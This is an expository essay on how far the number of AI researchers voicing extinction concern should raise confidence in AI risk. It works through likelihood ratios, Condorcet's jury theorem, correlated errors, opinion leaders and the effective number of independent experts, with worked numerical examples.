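# How much the breadth of expert concern about AI risk should raise confidence

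## How agreement among experts counts as evidence

Hundreds of AI researchers have signed public warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and in surveys of thousands of researchers, many respondents say there is a real chance of it. People who cite these facts usually infer that the risk is probably serious. A jury reasons the same way when several witnesses tell the same story, and so does a patient when a second doctor confirms a diagnosis. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians and philosophers have studied when such agreement should be trusted. Their results are somewhat hard to apply here, because the experts who agree about AI have often read the same arguments, studied with the same teachers and worked for the same employers.

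A judge here is anyone whose opinion is counted, whether they signed a warning, answered a survey or made a forecast. Their opinions concern an extinction-level outcome, which means human extinction or any similarly permanent and severe loss of human control.

Writers differ in how much they infer from expert concern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, concludes only that catastrophic scenarios deserve serious attention, because knowledgeable people, including some who build these systems, give them substantial probabilities. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, argues more boldly in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*. It attributes to AI researchers an average estimate of 14% for "very bad outcomes" once superintelligent AI exists, and asks whether the reader would join a test flight if the plane's engineers gave it a 14% chance of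 crashing. Journalists have also appealed to expert concern. In September 2026 a warning from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew accusations of fear marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) countered that influential figures had held the same position for years. Its examples were Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, with 10–20% for extinction; Elon Musk, with up to 20%; and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with 25% for things going "really, really badly".

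### Three claims

"Serious" can stand for any of three claims, and agreement among experts supports them unequally.

The most modest claim experts might agree on is that the risk is not negligible. Agreement on this is easiest to find, because someone who puts the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 3% and someone who puts it at 60% would both accept it. Katja Grace, a co-author of a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, interpreted the results this way. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* quotes New Scientist as reporting that most researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity".

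Experts disagree about how large the risk is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of p(doom), the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Axios, however, reports 10–20% for Hinton, so even one expert's number depends on which of his remarks a writer picks. Amodei's 25% may include outcomes well short of extinction. Averaging these figures would not produce a number that the experts agree on.

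The last claim is that governments should put this risk ahead of other uses of money and attention. The best-known public statement, from May 2023, makes this claim. It calls for reducing the risk to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as quoted by Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The statement gives no probability, so a person could sign it whether they put the risk at 2% or 90%. Field adds that prominent researchers hold "dramatically different views" on how large the risk is.

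How much priority AI risk deserves depends on its probability, what the countermeasures cost, whether they would work, and what else the money could do. Knowledge of machine learning gives a researcher no special authority on most of these. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much a planner should pay to eliminate the risk. The calculation needs separate probabilities for several scenarios, for which the paper found no expert estimates. PauseAI's aeroplane analogy persuades partly because it combines the three claims. It gives the size of the risk, relies on the competence of engineers who have seen many planes fly, and makes the decision easy, since a passenger who stays on the ground loses very little.

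### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), uses the likelihood ratio to measure what an expert's agreement with a claim is worth as evidence. This ratio is the probability that the expert would agree if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the expert would agree if it were false.

The reader starts with a prior, the probability he or she gave the claim before counting the evidence, expressed as odds. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose an expert would voice concern with probability 0.6 if the risk were real and 0.4 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. Concern from one mildly reliable expert therefore raises the reader's probability from 10% to about 14%, an increase of about four percentage points.

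If a second expert of the same quality independently reaches the same opinion, the odds go up by another factor of 1.5. Three such experts raise the reader's confidence to 27% and ten raise it to 86%, so counting experts is appealing even when each opinion is weak evidence.

If experts are equally good at recognising a real risk and a false alarm, each one who accepts the claim multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each one who rejects it divides them by 1.5. Only the margin then matters, so sixty experts against forty carry the same weight as twenty against none. If we only know how many experts agree, we can't tell how strong the evidence is. We also need to know, or have a good estimate of, how many considered the question and disagreed.

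People forget the likelihood ratio's denominator, which is the probability that an expert would give the same warning if the technology were safe. If he would warn about any powerful new technology, safe or dangerous, the ratio is 1 and his warning should not change anyone's confidence, however distinguished he is. The prior also matters. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a reader's confidence from 1% to about 9%, or from 50% to about 91%, so two readers can agree on the strength of the experts' testimony and still reach very different conclusions.

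### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical result on numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. It concerns a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two assumptions:

- **Competence.** Each judge has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.
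- **Independence.** Whether one judge is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.

Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely than a smaller one to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

If three independent judges each have competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single judge. That probability rises to 0.75 with 11 judges and 0.98 with 101. This happens because, as the number of judges grows, the share who are right settles near 60%, which is a majority.

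Weaker judges need more company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group sizes at which the majority passes 80%:

| Competence of each judge | Smallest odd group with a majority right more than 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.505 | 7,083 |
| 0.51 | 1,771 |
| 0.55 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 17 |

The advantage of a majority over a single judge reverses when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 judges is right only about 2% of the time, so a reader would do better to consult one of them at random.

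Whether AI experts are competent enough on this question for their agreement to count as evidence is open to dispute. Gizmodo's report on Grace's survey gave the usual argument in their favour, that people who know the technology and its past progress are in "a good position to make educated guesses" about its future. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) counters that most AI researchers work in sub-branches such as computer vision, which does not make them experts in AI safety, just as being a software developer does not make someone an expert in security. The paper uses this point against researchers who dismiss the danger, but it applies equally to those who are worried. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that a judge who is wrong more often than right can become competent by reversing all his answers once he notices. But noticing requires feedback, and nobody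 has a record of past extinctions to check answers against.

The theorem's usefulness also depends on the question asked. If researchers were asked whether AI will cause an extinction-level outcome, most would answer no, because most give it a probability well under one half. Applying Condorcet's theorem to those answers would imply near-certainty that humanity is safe, which is absurd, because a researcher who says "5%" is not claiming that humanity is safe. The yes-or-no question that suits the theorem is whether the evidence supports a risk too large to ignore.

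A claim about the size of the risk is harder for a majority to get right because it is more specific. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example that you ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning, which seems unlikely even if it is true. Similarly, a judge who can tell whether the risk exceeds 1% may have little chance of recognising that it lies between 10% and 12%. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to questions with more than two answers, where each judge need only be more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one. This would help with estimating the size of the risk if judges met that weaker condition, but it is doubtful that they do, since their estimates range from 0% to almost 100%.

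### Independence given the truth

Competent judges can agree without copying one another, because they are answering the same question correctly. Near-unanimity among experts therefore doesn't prove that they violate Condorcet's second assumption. Suppose two judges, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, independently assess a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Both are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01, so they give the same answer 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. The extra agreement comes entirely from the judges' ability to tell whether the claim is true, which is also what makes them worth asking.

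The useful condition is independence given the truth. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains it with jurors. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, that raises the probability that he is guilty, and so the probability that another competent juror thinks so too. Their opinions are therefore not independent in the plain sense. But once we hold the truth fixed, say by supposing that the defendant is innocent, we should learn nothing more about the second juror's opinion from the first's. If we still do, something besides the truth is influencing both of them. In the paper's example, all the jurors see more good in the defendant on sunny days, so their verdicts are correlated whether or not he did it.

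The version of the theorem that uses this condition requires judges to be right more often than not both when the claim is true and when it is false. An expert who always warns of danger does not meet the second requirement.

Goldman's quotient measures how much evidence a further expert adds. When expert Y agrees with expert X, who has already been counted, the quotient is the probability that Y would agree if the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it is false. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. If Y would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 70% of the time when it is false, the quotient is about 1.14. Y's agreement then adds some evidence, but less than that of the independent expert in the earlier example, whose quotient was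 1.5.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's treatment of followers is not true in general. It might fail, for example, when a follower checked several leaders' records before choosing one, since that choice gives a newcomer some reason to trust the leader. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett instead judges agreement by what an observer could have expected. If the observer could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief counts for no more as evidence than one person's.

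Experts don't have to work in isolation for their agreement to count as evidence. On Goldman's account, one expert can listen to another's reasons, look for objections the other never considered, answer them, and only then agree. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, also distinguishes taking a colleague's word from weighing a colleague's argument, and proves that agreement among more autonomous experts is stronger evidence of truth. He compares two groups that are equally likely to accept a claim unanimously when it is true, and whose individual members are equally likely to accept it. The group whose members rely more on one another is then more likely to be unanimous overall. Since the two groups are equally likely to be unanimous when the claim is true, the less autonomous group must be more likely to be unanimous when it is false.

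### Correlation, selection and shared error

Correlation, the tendency of experts to go wrong together, can weaken the inference from expert concern to real risk. It can arise even when experts don't talk to each other, since researchers who answer a survey privately may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. If those mislead one expert, they will probably mislead the next, so each additional expert adds less evidence than the last.

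**Selection** affects whose opinions reach the reader. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question that researchers had answered in a 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer before the event of about 50%, against 5% among the researchers. The paper gives self-selection as one likely reason, along with changes in wording, differences between the two populations and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. People who attend an event about extinction, or sign a letter about it, are not a random sample. Even if everyone in such a group were competent and independent, counting their opinions would still mislead, because people who disagree tend not to take part.

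A **shared error** is a single mistake that misleads a whole group. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Jurors who study the recording carefully convict him, and only inattentive jurors reach the right verdict, so adding jurors or having them take more care does not help. Similarly, an argument about AI risk could convince almost every capable person who studies it and still be wrong. If there is a one-in-four chance that experts would voice the same concern even if the risk were negligible, their agreement can multiply a reader's odds that the risk is more than negligible by at most four, whether ten or ten thousand of them agree.

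## How correlated judgments limit a majority's reliability

Condorcet's theorem works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If something misleads many judges at once, they err in the same direction, and adding more judges doesn't cancel out their mistakes. Since the 1980s, economists, philosophers and mathematicians have replaced Condorcet's independence assumption with various kinds of dependence and calculated how reliable a large majority would then be.

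In most of their models, some circumstance that the judges share, such as an influential colleague or a misleading piece of evidence, raises or lowers every judge's chance of being right on a given question. Once that circumstance is fixed, the judges are independent, so the majority of a very large group is right if each judge's chance is then above one half and wrong if it is below. If the circumstance puts that chance below one half a quarter of the time, even an unlimited crowd is right only three-quarters of the time.

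### Following an opinion leader

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) studies majorities whose members depend on one another. In its opinion-leader model, the judges and a leader are all equally competent. Each judge copies the leader's answer with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on his own judgment.

Suppose competence is 0.6 and judges copy the leader one time in ten. When the leader is wrong, a judge is right only by not copying and then answering correctly, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This is above one half, so the majority of a large group will overrule the leader's mistake. If judges copy one time in five, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the majority will repeat the mistake.

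Goodin and Spiekermann (2012) give the general threshold in *Epistemic aspects of representative government*. The majority's reliability approaches 1 as the group grows only if each judge's probability of copying the leader is below (p − 0.5)/p, where p is the judges' competence. Above that threshold, a very large majority is only as reliable as the leader. The threshold is about 44% for judges with competence 0.9, 17% for judges with competence 0.6, and 2% for judges with competence 0.51, who are barely better than chance.

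Even when copying stays below the threshold, a group needs more judges to reach the same reliability. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to judges of unequal competence and gives a formula for the group size that guarantees a given reliability. By this formula, about 150 independent judges with competence 0.6 are enough to guarantee a correct majority 95% of the time. If the judges copy a leader one time in ten, the formula requires about 940.

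A better leader can make a large majority less reliable. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) compares two leaders of a group whose members are each right 55% of the time when they judge for themselves. If members of a large group like this copy their leader more than about 9% of the time, the majority will almost certainly be wrong whenever he is. One leader is right 60% of the time, and members copy him 5% of the time. The other is right 80% of the time, and members copy him 20% of the time because they trust him more. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% with the weaker leader but only 80% with the better one. Cato and Inoue assume that people pay more attention to leaders who are usually right, which is sensible for each person but makes the group's judgments less independent. On this account, a respected AI researcher could reduce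 the value of other researchers' agreement more than an eccentric whom nobody copies.

Having several leaders helps if they disagree or formed their views separately. Goodin and Spiekermann note that the influence of many uncorrelated leaders largely cancels out. If the leaders all agree for a common reason, the group is no better off than with one leader.

### Judging from the same evidence

Judges can also make the same mistake without copying one another. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that every juror sees the same evidence and, given that evidence, forms an opinion independently. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. They think the model describes many expert panels as well as juries.

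For example, suppose the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time, and each judge independently reads it correctly with probability 0.7. A single judge is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, where the second term covers judges who misread misleading evidence and so get the right answer. A majority of eleven judges is right 75% of the time, and a majority of a hundred or so is right 80% of the time. Adding more judges makes almost no difference after that, because the majority already reads the evidence correctly almost every time, and the evidence is still misleading 20% of the time.

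Dietrich and List also show that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In the example, suppose an observer starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely and learns only how the jurors voted. He can never be more than 80% confident that the defendant is guilty, so if the law requires 95%, no jury is large enough.

Judges share more than evidence, and Dietrich and Spiekermann count everything that affects all of them at once, including distractions such as a hot room, as part of the problem the group faces. We can then defend either of Condorcet's assumptions, that judges are independent and that they are competent, but not both at once. Averaged over many problems, judges are plausibly right more often than not, but they aren't independent, because a misleading problem misleads all of them. On one particular problem, they are plausibly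 independent, but we can't assume they are competent, because the problem might be a misleading one.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to assume only a *tendency to competence*. Judges may do worse than chance on some problems, but any level of competence above one half must be at least as common across problems as the level equally far below it, so 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3. They prove that larger groups are then more reliable than smaller ones, but that reliability levels off below 1 unless judges are better than chance on every problem. If competence is 0.7 on three-quarters of problems and 0.3 on the rest, a single judge is right 60% of the time and the majority of an unlimited crowd is right 75% of the time.

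A large majority of researchers is probably right about AI risk if the available arguments and experiments mostly support the right conclusion, and probably wrong if they mostly support the wrong one. We can't tell which is the case by counting the researchers.

Discussion among judges does less harm in this theorem than in Condorcet's. Information that judges exchange becomes part of the problem they all face, so they can still be independent given that problem. Ideally, the shared information also makes each judge more competent.

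### A crowd that is right 74% of the time

A simple model of contagious opinions uses an urn, as in work by Sven Berg and Krishna Ladha in the 1990s. In this example, the urn starts with 54 white balls for right answers and 36 black balls for wrong ones. Each judge draws a ball at random, gives that answer, and puts the ball back along with ten more of the same colour. The first judge is right with probability 54/90 = 0.6. If he was right, 64 of the 100 balls are now white, so the second judge is right with probability 0.64. If he was wrong, the second judge is right with probability 0.54. The difference between these probabilities, 0.1, is the two judges' error correlation. Every other pair of judges has the same error correlation, and each judge taken alone still has competence 0.6.

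Statisticians call the resulting distribution of right answers beta-binomial. It also arises when nobody influences anyone but some questions are harder than others, if competence varies across questions according to a beta distribution with mean 0.6. As an independent crowd grows, its share of right answers settles at 60%, but here the share settles at a different value for each question, often between about 45% and 75%. It ends up below one half on about 26% of questions, so even an unlimited crowd has a correct majority only about 74% of the time. Nine independent judges with competence 0.6, or ten who break ties by tossing a coin, do about as well, at 73%.

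If judges are as good at recognising a false claim as a true one, a claim's endorsement by the majority of this unlimited crowd has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Despite the crowd's size, this raises a prior of 10% only to about 24%. One such judge's endorsement, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raises it to 14%.

Nobody has measured the error correlation among AI researchers, so 0.1 is an assumption. It is a fairly mild one, since learning that one judge was right raises another's chance of being right only from 0.60 to 0.64.

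### What the correlation doesn't tell us

The error correlation between pairs of judges is not enough to calculate a majority's reliability. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) shows this with three jurors who are each right with probability 0.75. If they are independent, their majority is right with probability 0.844. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the probability can be anything from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on how often all three are right together.

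At the lower extreme, all three jurors are right 55% of the time, exactly two are right 15% of the time, and exactly one is right 30% of the time. At the upper extreme, all three are right 45% of the time, exactly two are right 45% of the time, and all three are wrong 10% of the time. Each juror's competence and each pair's correlation are the same at both extremes. The majority does better at the upper extreme because the jurors' mistakes are concentrated in the few cases where all three are wrong, so the majority is right whenever they disagree.

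Kaniovski gets a definite answer by adding assumptions. If all the dependence lies in the pairs, with no additional tendency for three or more jurors to agree, positive correlation always makes a competent jury less reliable, and the three jurors' majority is right with probability 0.788. Under a different way of choosing among the possibilities, the correlation has no effect and the probability stays at 0.844. The assumption about pairs is also hard to apply to large groups, because it rules out a common positive correlation above 0.02 among 101 jurors.

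The opinion-leader model also shows that one person can sway a majority even when the average correlation between judges is low. When the leader is as competent as the judges, the error correlation between two judges is the square of the probability that a judge copies the leader. Judges who copy one time in five have a correlation of only 0.04, less than half that in the urn model. But with competence 0.6, the majority of an unlimited number of them is right only 60% of the time, compared with 74% in the urn model.

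Ladha (1992) showed that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between judges is below a certain bound. As Kaniovski summarises the result, the bound allows less dependence for larger juries. With competence 0.6, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality shows that a very large majority is more reliable than a single judge whenever the average correlation is below about 0.028, whatever form the dependence takes. The leader model has exactly this correlation at its threshold, where judges copy the leader one time in six, and no other form of dependence with the same average correlation can reduce the majority's reliability further.

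Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general result that covers estimates of quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. As a crowd grows, its collective answer converges on the truth if its members tend towards the right answer on average, aren't too erratic, and the average covariance between members' answers (an unscaled version of correlation) shrinks towards zero. Individual pairs of members can still be strongly correlated.

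Suppose 10,000 researchers work in teams of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 between teammates' judgments and none between teams. Each researcher's judgment is correlated with those of only 19 of the other 9,999, so the average correlation is about 0.001. If the field grows by adding more teams of the same size, the average keeps falling and Pivato's theorem applies. If the same book has persuaded everyone in the field, the correlation doesn't fall as the field grows. Pivato also shows that a crowd can still converge on the truth when its members influence one another through a social network that isn't too densely connected, or after deliberation in which nobody is too influential.

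Pivato also describes Kaniovski and Alexander Zaigraev's (2011) finding that, for one special kind of correlation, a suitable voting threshold other than a simple majority cancels out the correlation's effect. An observer of AI researchers would struggle to use this result, since choosing the threshold requires knowing how the researchers' errors are correlated.

### When a larger group does worse

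In the models so far, adding judges often helps less than Condorcet's theorem implies, and in some it makes the majority less reliable. The table gives the probability of a correct majority for judges with competence 0.6. In the last column, the leader also has competence 0.6 and doesn't vote.

| Number of judges | Independent | Urn model, error correlation 0.1 | Copying a leader one time in five |
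|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1,001 | almost 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The group with a leader is most reliable at around 40 judges, when its majority is right about 75% of the time, and becomes less reliable as it grows beyond that. When the leader is wrong, each judge has a 48% chance of being right, so the majority of a small group may still be right by luck. This becomes less likely as the group grows. The chance is 34% with 101 judges and only 10% with 1,001.

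Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the leader model breaks their condition. Competence is 0.48 whenever the leader is wrong, 40% of the time, but it is never the matching 0.52. The urn model satisfies the condition, so its majority becomes more reliable with every pair of added judges, though the gains soon become negligible.

Adding judges can also make a majority less reliable in Kaniovski's model, which includes correlations between pairs of votes but no higher-order ones. If three jurors are each right 75% of the time and the correlation between any two votes is 0.4, their majority is right only 73% of the time. When these jurors disagree, the dissenter is right more often than the other two. Kaniovski shows that enlarging the jury can do harm only up to a certain size, after which it helps.

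A larger group can do worse even when its members judge independently, if the new members are less competent. If someone who is right 90% of the time forms a committee with two people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 75% of the time. Jacob Paroush (1998) showed that even when every judge is better than chance, the majority's reliability can fall to one half if the competence of new judges falls towards one half fast enough. Giving the better judges more weight would help, but that requires knowing who they are. Surveys that count every respondent equally don't weight respondents this way, so a larger sample of researchers isn't necessarily better if it reaches people who have thought less about the question.

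### The ceiling set by a shared error

In the urn model, a bare majority's reliability is limited, but near-unanimity is very strong evidence. If 90% of an unlimited crowd accept a claim, and the judges are equally good with true and false claims, the likelihood ratio is about 52, because the model makes it very rare for 90% of the judges to be wrong. Real experts might all be wrong more often, for example because they all accept the same flawed argument.

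To allow for correlated judgments, let b be the probability that the group would voice the same concern even if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the group would voice the concern if the claim were true, divided by b. The first probability can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1/b. If b is 0.2, the group's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most 5.

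Extra judges can soon stop helping when they share a source of error. Suppose that when the claim is false, a shared error makes everyone voice concern 20% of the time, and the rest of the time each judge independently voices concern with probability 0.4. Suppose also that when the claim is true, every judge is certain to voice concern, which makes their agreement count for as much as possible. If n judges all voice concern, the likelihood ratio is 1/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4ⁿ). This comes to 1.9 for one judge, 4.0 for three and almost 5 for ten. Without the shared error, three judges would give a ratio of about 16 and ten would give more than 9,500.

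A likelihood ratio of 5 raises a prior of 1% to about 5%, a prior of 10% to about 36% and a prior of 50% to about 83%. If agreement among experts can't provide a ratio above 5, it can still matter a lot to someone who was undecided, but it can't bring a sceptic close to certainty.

The ratio can also be well below the ceiling, because experts may fail to voice concern about a real risk. In the earlier example of shared evidence that misleads 20% of the time, an unlimited jury convicts 80% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones, so a conviction has a likelihood ratio of 4, even though b is 0.2.

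Estimating b for AI risk takes judgment, because there is no record of similar cases to count. Someone who thinks researchers would worry about any technology this powerful might put it at 0.5, in which case their agreement can at most double the odds. Someone who thinks researchers have strong reasons to play down dangers in their own field might put it at 0.05, and then their agreement could multiply the odds by up to 20. Surveying another thousand researchers would help settle this only if some of them would have avoided the mistake that the others might be making.

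## The effective number of independent experts

The results on majorities concern yes-or-no answers, but experts on AI risk more often give numerical estimates, which a reader will probably average. We can measure how much correlation reduces the accuracy of that average by asking how many independent experts would produce an equally accurate one. This is the group's effective number.

Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity, each with some error. Over many questions, every judge's errors average zero and have variance σ², the average squared error. The errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ².

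The error of the group's average is the sum of the individual errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of that sum divided by n². The sum's variance consists of n individual variances and n(n−1) covariances, because each of the n judges pairs with n−1 others. This gives

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²]/n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

With independent judges ρ is zero, and the average of m of them has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives

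effective number = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.1, nine judges count as five independent ones, 81 count as nine, and no number of judges counts as more than ten. The table gives effective numbers for 35 judges, 350 judges (as many as a list of signatories might include) and an unlimited number.

| Error correlation ρ | 35 judges | 350 judges | Unlimited |
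|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 350 | Unlimited |
| 0.01 | 26 | 78 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 21 | 44 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

In a large group, even a very small correlation between judges' errors greatly reduces the effective number of independent judges. At ρ = 0.02, knowing one judge's error tells you almost nothing about another's, yet the effective size of a group of 350 falls by seven-eighths, to about 44. At ρ = 0.3, increasing the group from 35 to 350 adds the equivalent of about a fifth of an independent judge.

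The limit is easier to understand if we split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a private part. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) show in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that this structure produces equal correlations, with ρ as the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Averaging cancels the private errors but not the shared one. If judges typically miss by 10 percentage points and ρ is 0.1, the average of an unlimited number of judges still typically misses by about 3 points.

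In practice, the correlation between judges varies from pair to pair, but Diebold and colleagues prove that the variance formula still holds when ρ is the average covariance between judges divided by their average variance.

### The limits of dependent sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the equivalent number of independent sources a standard idea in decision analysis. They consider a decision maker who consults several sources whose errors are jointly normal. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they calculate how much uncertainty remains after the decision maker hears a group of equally correlated experts, then solve for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty. They describe the resulting upper bounds as "remarkably low".

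Most of the value comes from the first few experts. If ρ is 0.5, two experts are worth 1.33 independent ones, three are worth 1.5 and ten are worth 1.82. The tenth adds about 0.02. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, summarise Clemen and Winkler as finding that one more correlated expert usually brings very little information. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that in some cases one can only put lower and upper bounds on the number of independent experts to whom a dependent group is equivalent.

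Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* also concludes that, to someone making a decision, even a very long list of dependent sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information. Suppose a planner must accept or reject a project whose net benefit is as likely to be negative as positive, and a judge's typical error is as large as the planner's initial uncertainty. If everything is normally distributed, one judge gives the planner 71% of the value of knowing the true benefit. Two judges with an error correlation of 0.5 give 76%, and an unlimited number of such judges give 82%, while ten independent judges would give 95%.

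Economists have measured how correlated their forecast errors are, because they can check their forecasts every quarter. Diebold and colleagues used the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which averaged 38 participants per quarter between 1968 and 2023. They averaged the forecasts of random groups of different sizes and measured how fast the errors shrank as the groups grew. An error correlation of 0.80–0.84 fits this pattern for forecasts of economic growth, and 0.58–0.65 fits it for inflation.

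By the formula, 38 such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. For growth in the nearest quarter they forecast, averaging five forecasts cut the mean squared error of a single forecaster by 16%, and averaging fifteen cut it by 18%. The forecasters rely on much the same information, and recessions tend to surprise them at the same time.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, found even higher correlations, from 0.82 to 0.96, between the errors of four leading econometric models, which are systems of equations that forecast the economy. Over the roughly 45 quarters studied, the four models together were worth at most about 1.2 independent ones. AI researchers' views on extinction may be more or less correlated than this, and the economic data can't settle which. But the data do show that a correlation of 0.1 would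 be low for a profession whose members study the same evidence.

### Judges who belong to groups

A single correlation is a crude description of a field in which some people work closely together and others have never met. Suppose instead that the n judges fall into groups of s people each, with correlation ρ₁ between members of the same group and a lower correlation ρ₂ between members of different groups. Each judge then has s−1 close colleagues and n−s more distant ones, and the formula becomes

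effective number = n/(1 + (s−1)ρ₁ + (n−s)ρ₂)

If 350 judges are split into seven groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 within groups and 0.05 between them, they are equivalent to 350 / (1 + 49 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.05), or about 11.4 independent judges. Pairs in the same group make up 14% of all pairs but add about as much to the denominator as the other 86%. With the same correlations, 35 groups of ten would be equivalent to about 17 independent judges, and two groups of 175 to fewer than six.

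Adding a new group of experts helps more than adding members to an existing one. An eighth group of 50 people raises the effective number from 11.4 to 12.0. If the same 50 people join an existing group instead, and every opinion counts equally, the effective number falls to 11.0, because the average then leans towards that group's views. Averaging within each group first, and then across the seven groups, avoids this loss, but the extra people still add almost nothing.

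As the number of groups grows, the effective number of experts approaches 1/ρ₂. With a correlation of 0.05 between groups, no number of laboratories or university departments would count as more than 20 independent judges. With only seven groups, the limit is 7/(ρ₁ + 6ρ₂), or about 11.7, however large each group becomes.

Choosing the most accurate experts can therefore conflict with choosing diverse ones. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* studies how to choose a panel from several types of forecaster when people of the same type have more strongly related errors. Small panels should consist mostly of the most accurate type, and large panels mostly of the type whose members' errors are least related to one another. Suppose specialists have an error variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with one another, while outsiders have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.2. The average forecast of one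 or two specialists has a lower error variance than that of the same number of outsiders, but three outsiders do slightly better than three specialists. In very large panels, the variance approaches 0.5 for specialists and 0.2 for outsiders.

Clemen and Winkler suggest a similar division for economic forecasts. They propose treating forecasters as interchangeable only within each type, such as econometric models or economists who use their own judgment.

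### The weight of evidence for a claim

Judging whether a claim is true, such as the claim that the risk is too large to ignore, requires a likelihood ratio rather than an average. The effective number applies here too. Each independent judge's likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, so the logarithms of the ratios add, which makes the logarithm a convenient scale for weighing evidence.

Suppose each judge receives a signal, a number that summarises how convincing the evidence looks to him. The signal is normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is d/2 if the claim is true and −d/2 if it is false, so d measures how well a judge can tell the two cases apart. A signal of x has a log likelihood ratio of d × x.

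Now let the signals of any two judges have correlation ρ, whichever case holds. The log likelihood ratio for the whole group is then

d × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

The group's log likelihood ratio equals d times the average signal times the effective number. Every signal has the same weight because the judges are equally good and equally correlated. If the claim is true, the average signal has an expected value of d/2, so the expected log likelihood ratio is d²/2 for a single judge and d²/2 times the effective number for the group. On this scale, a group with an effective number of ten provides, on average, ten times as much evidence as one judge, however many people belong to it.

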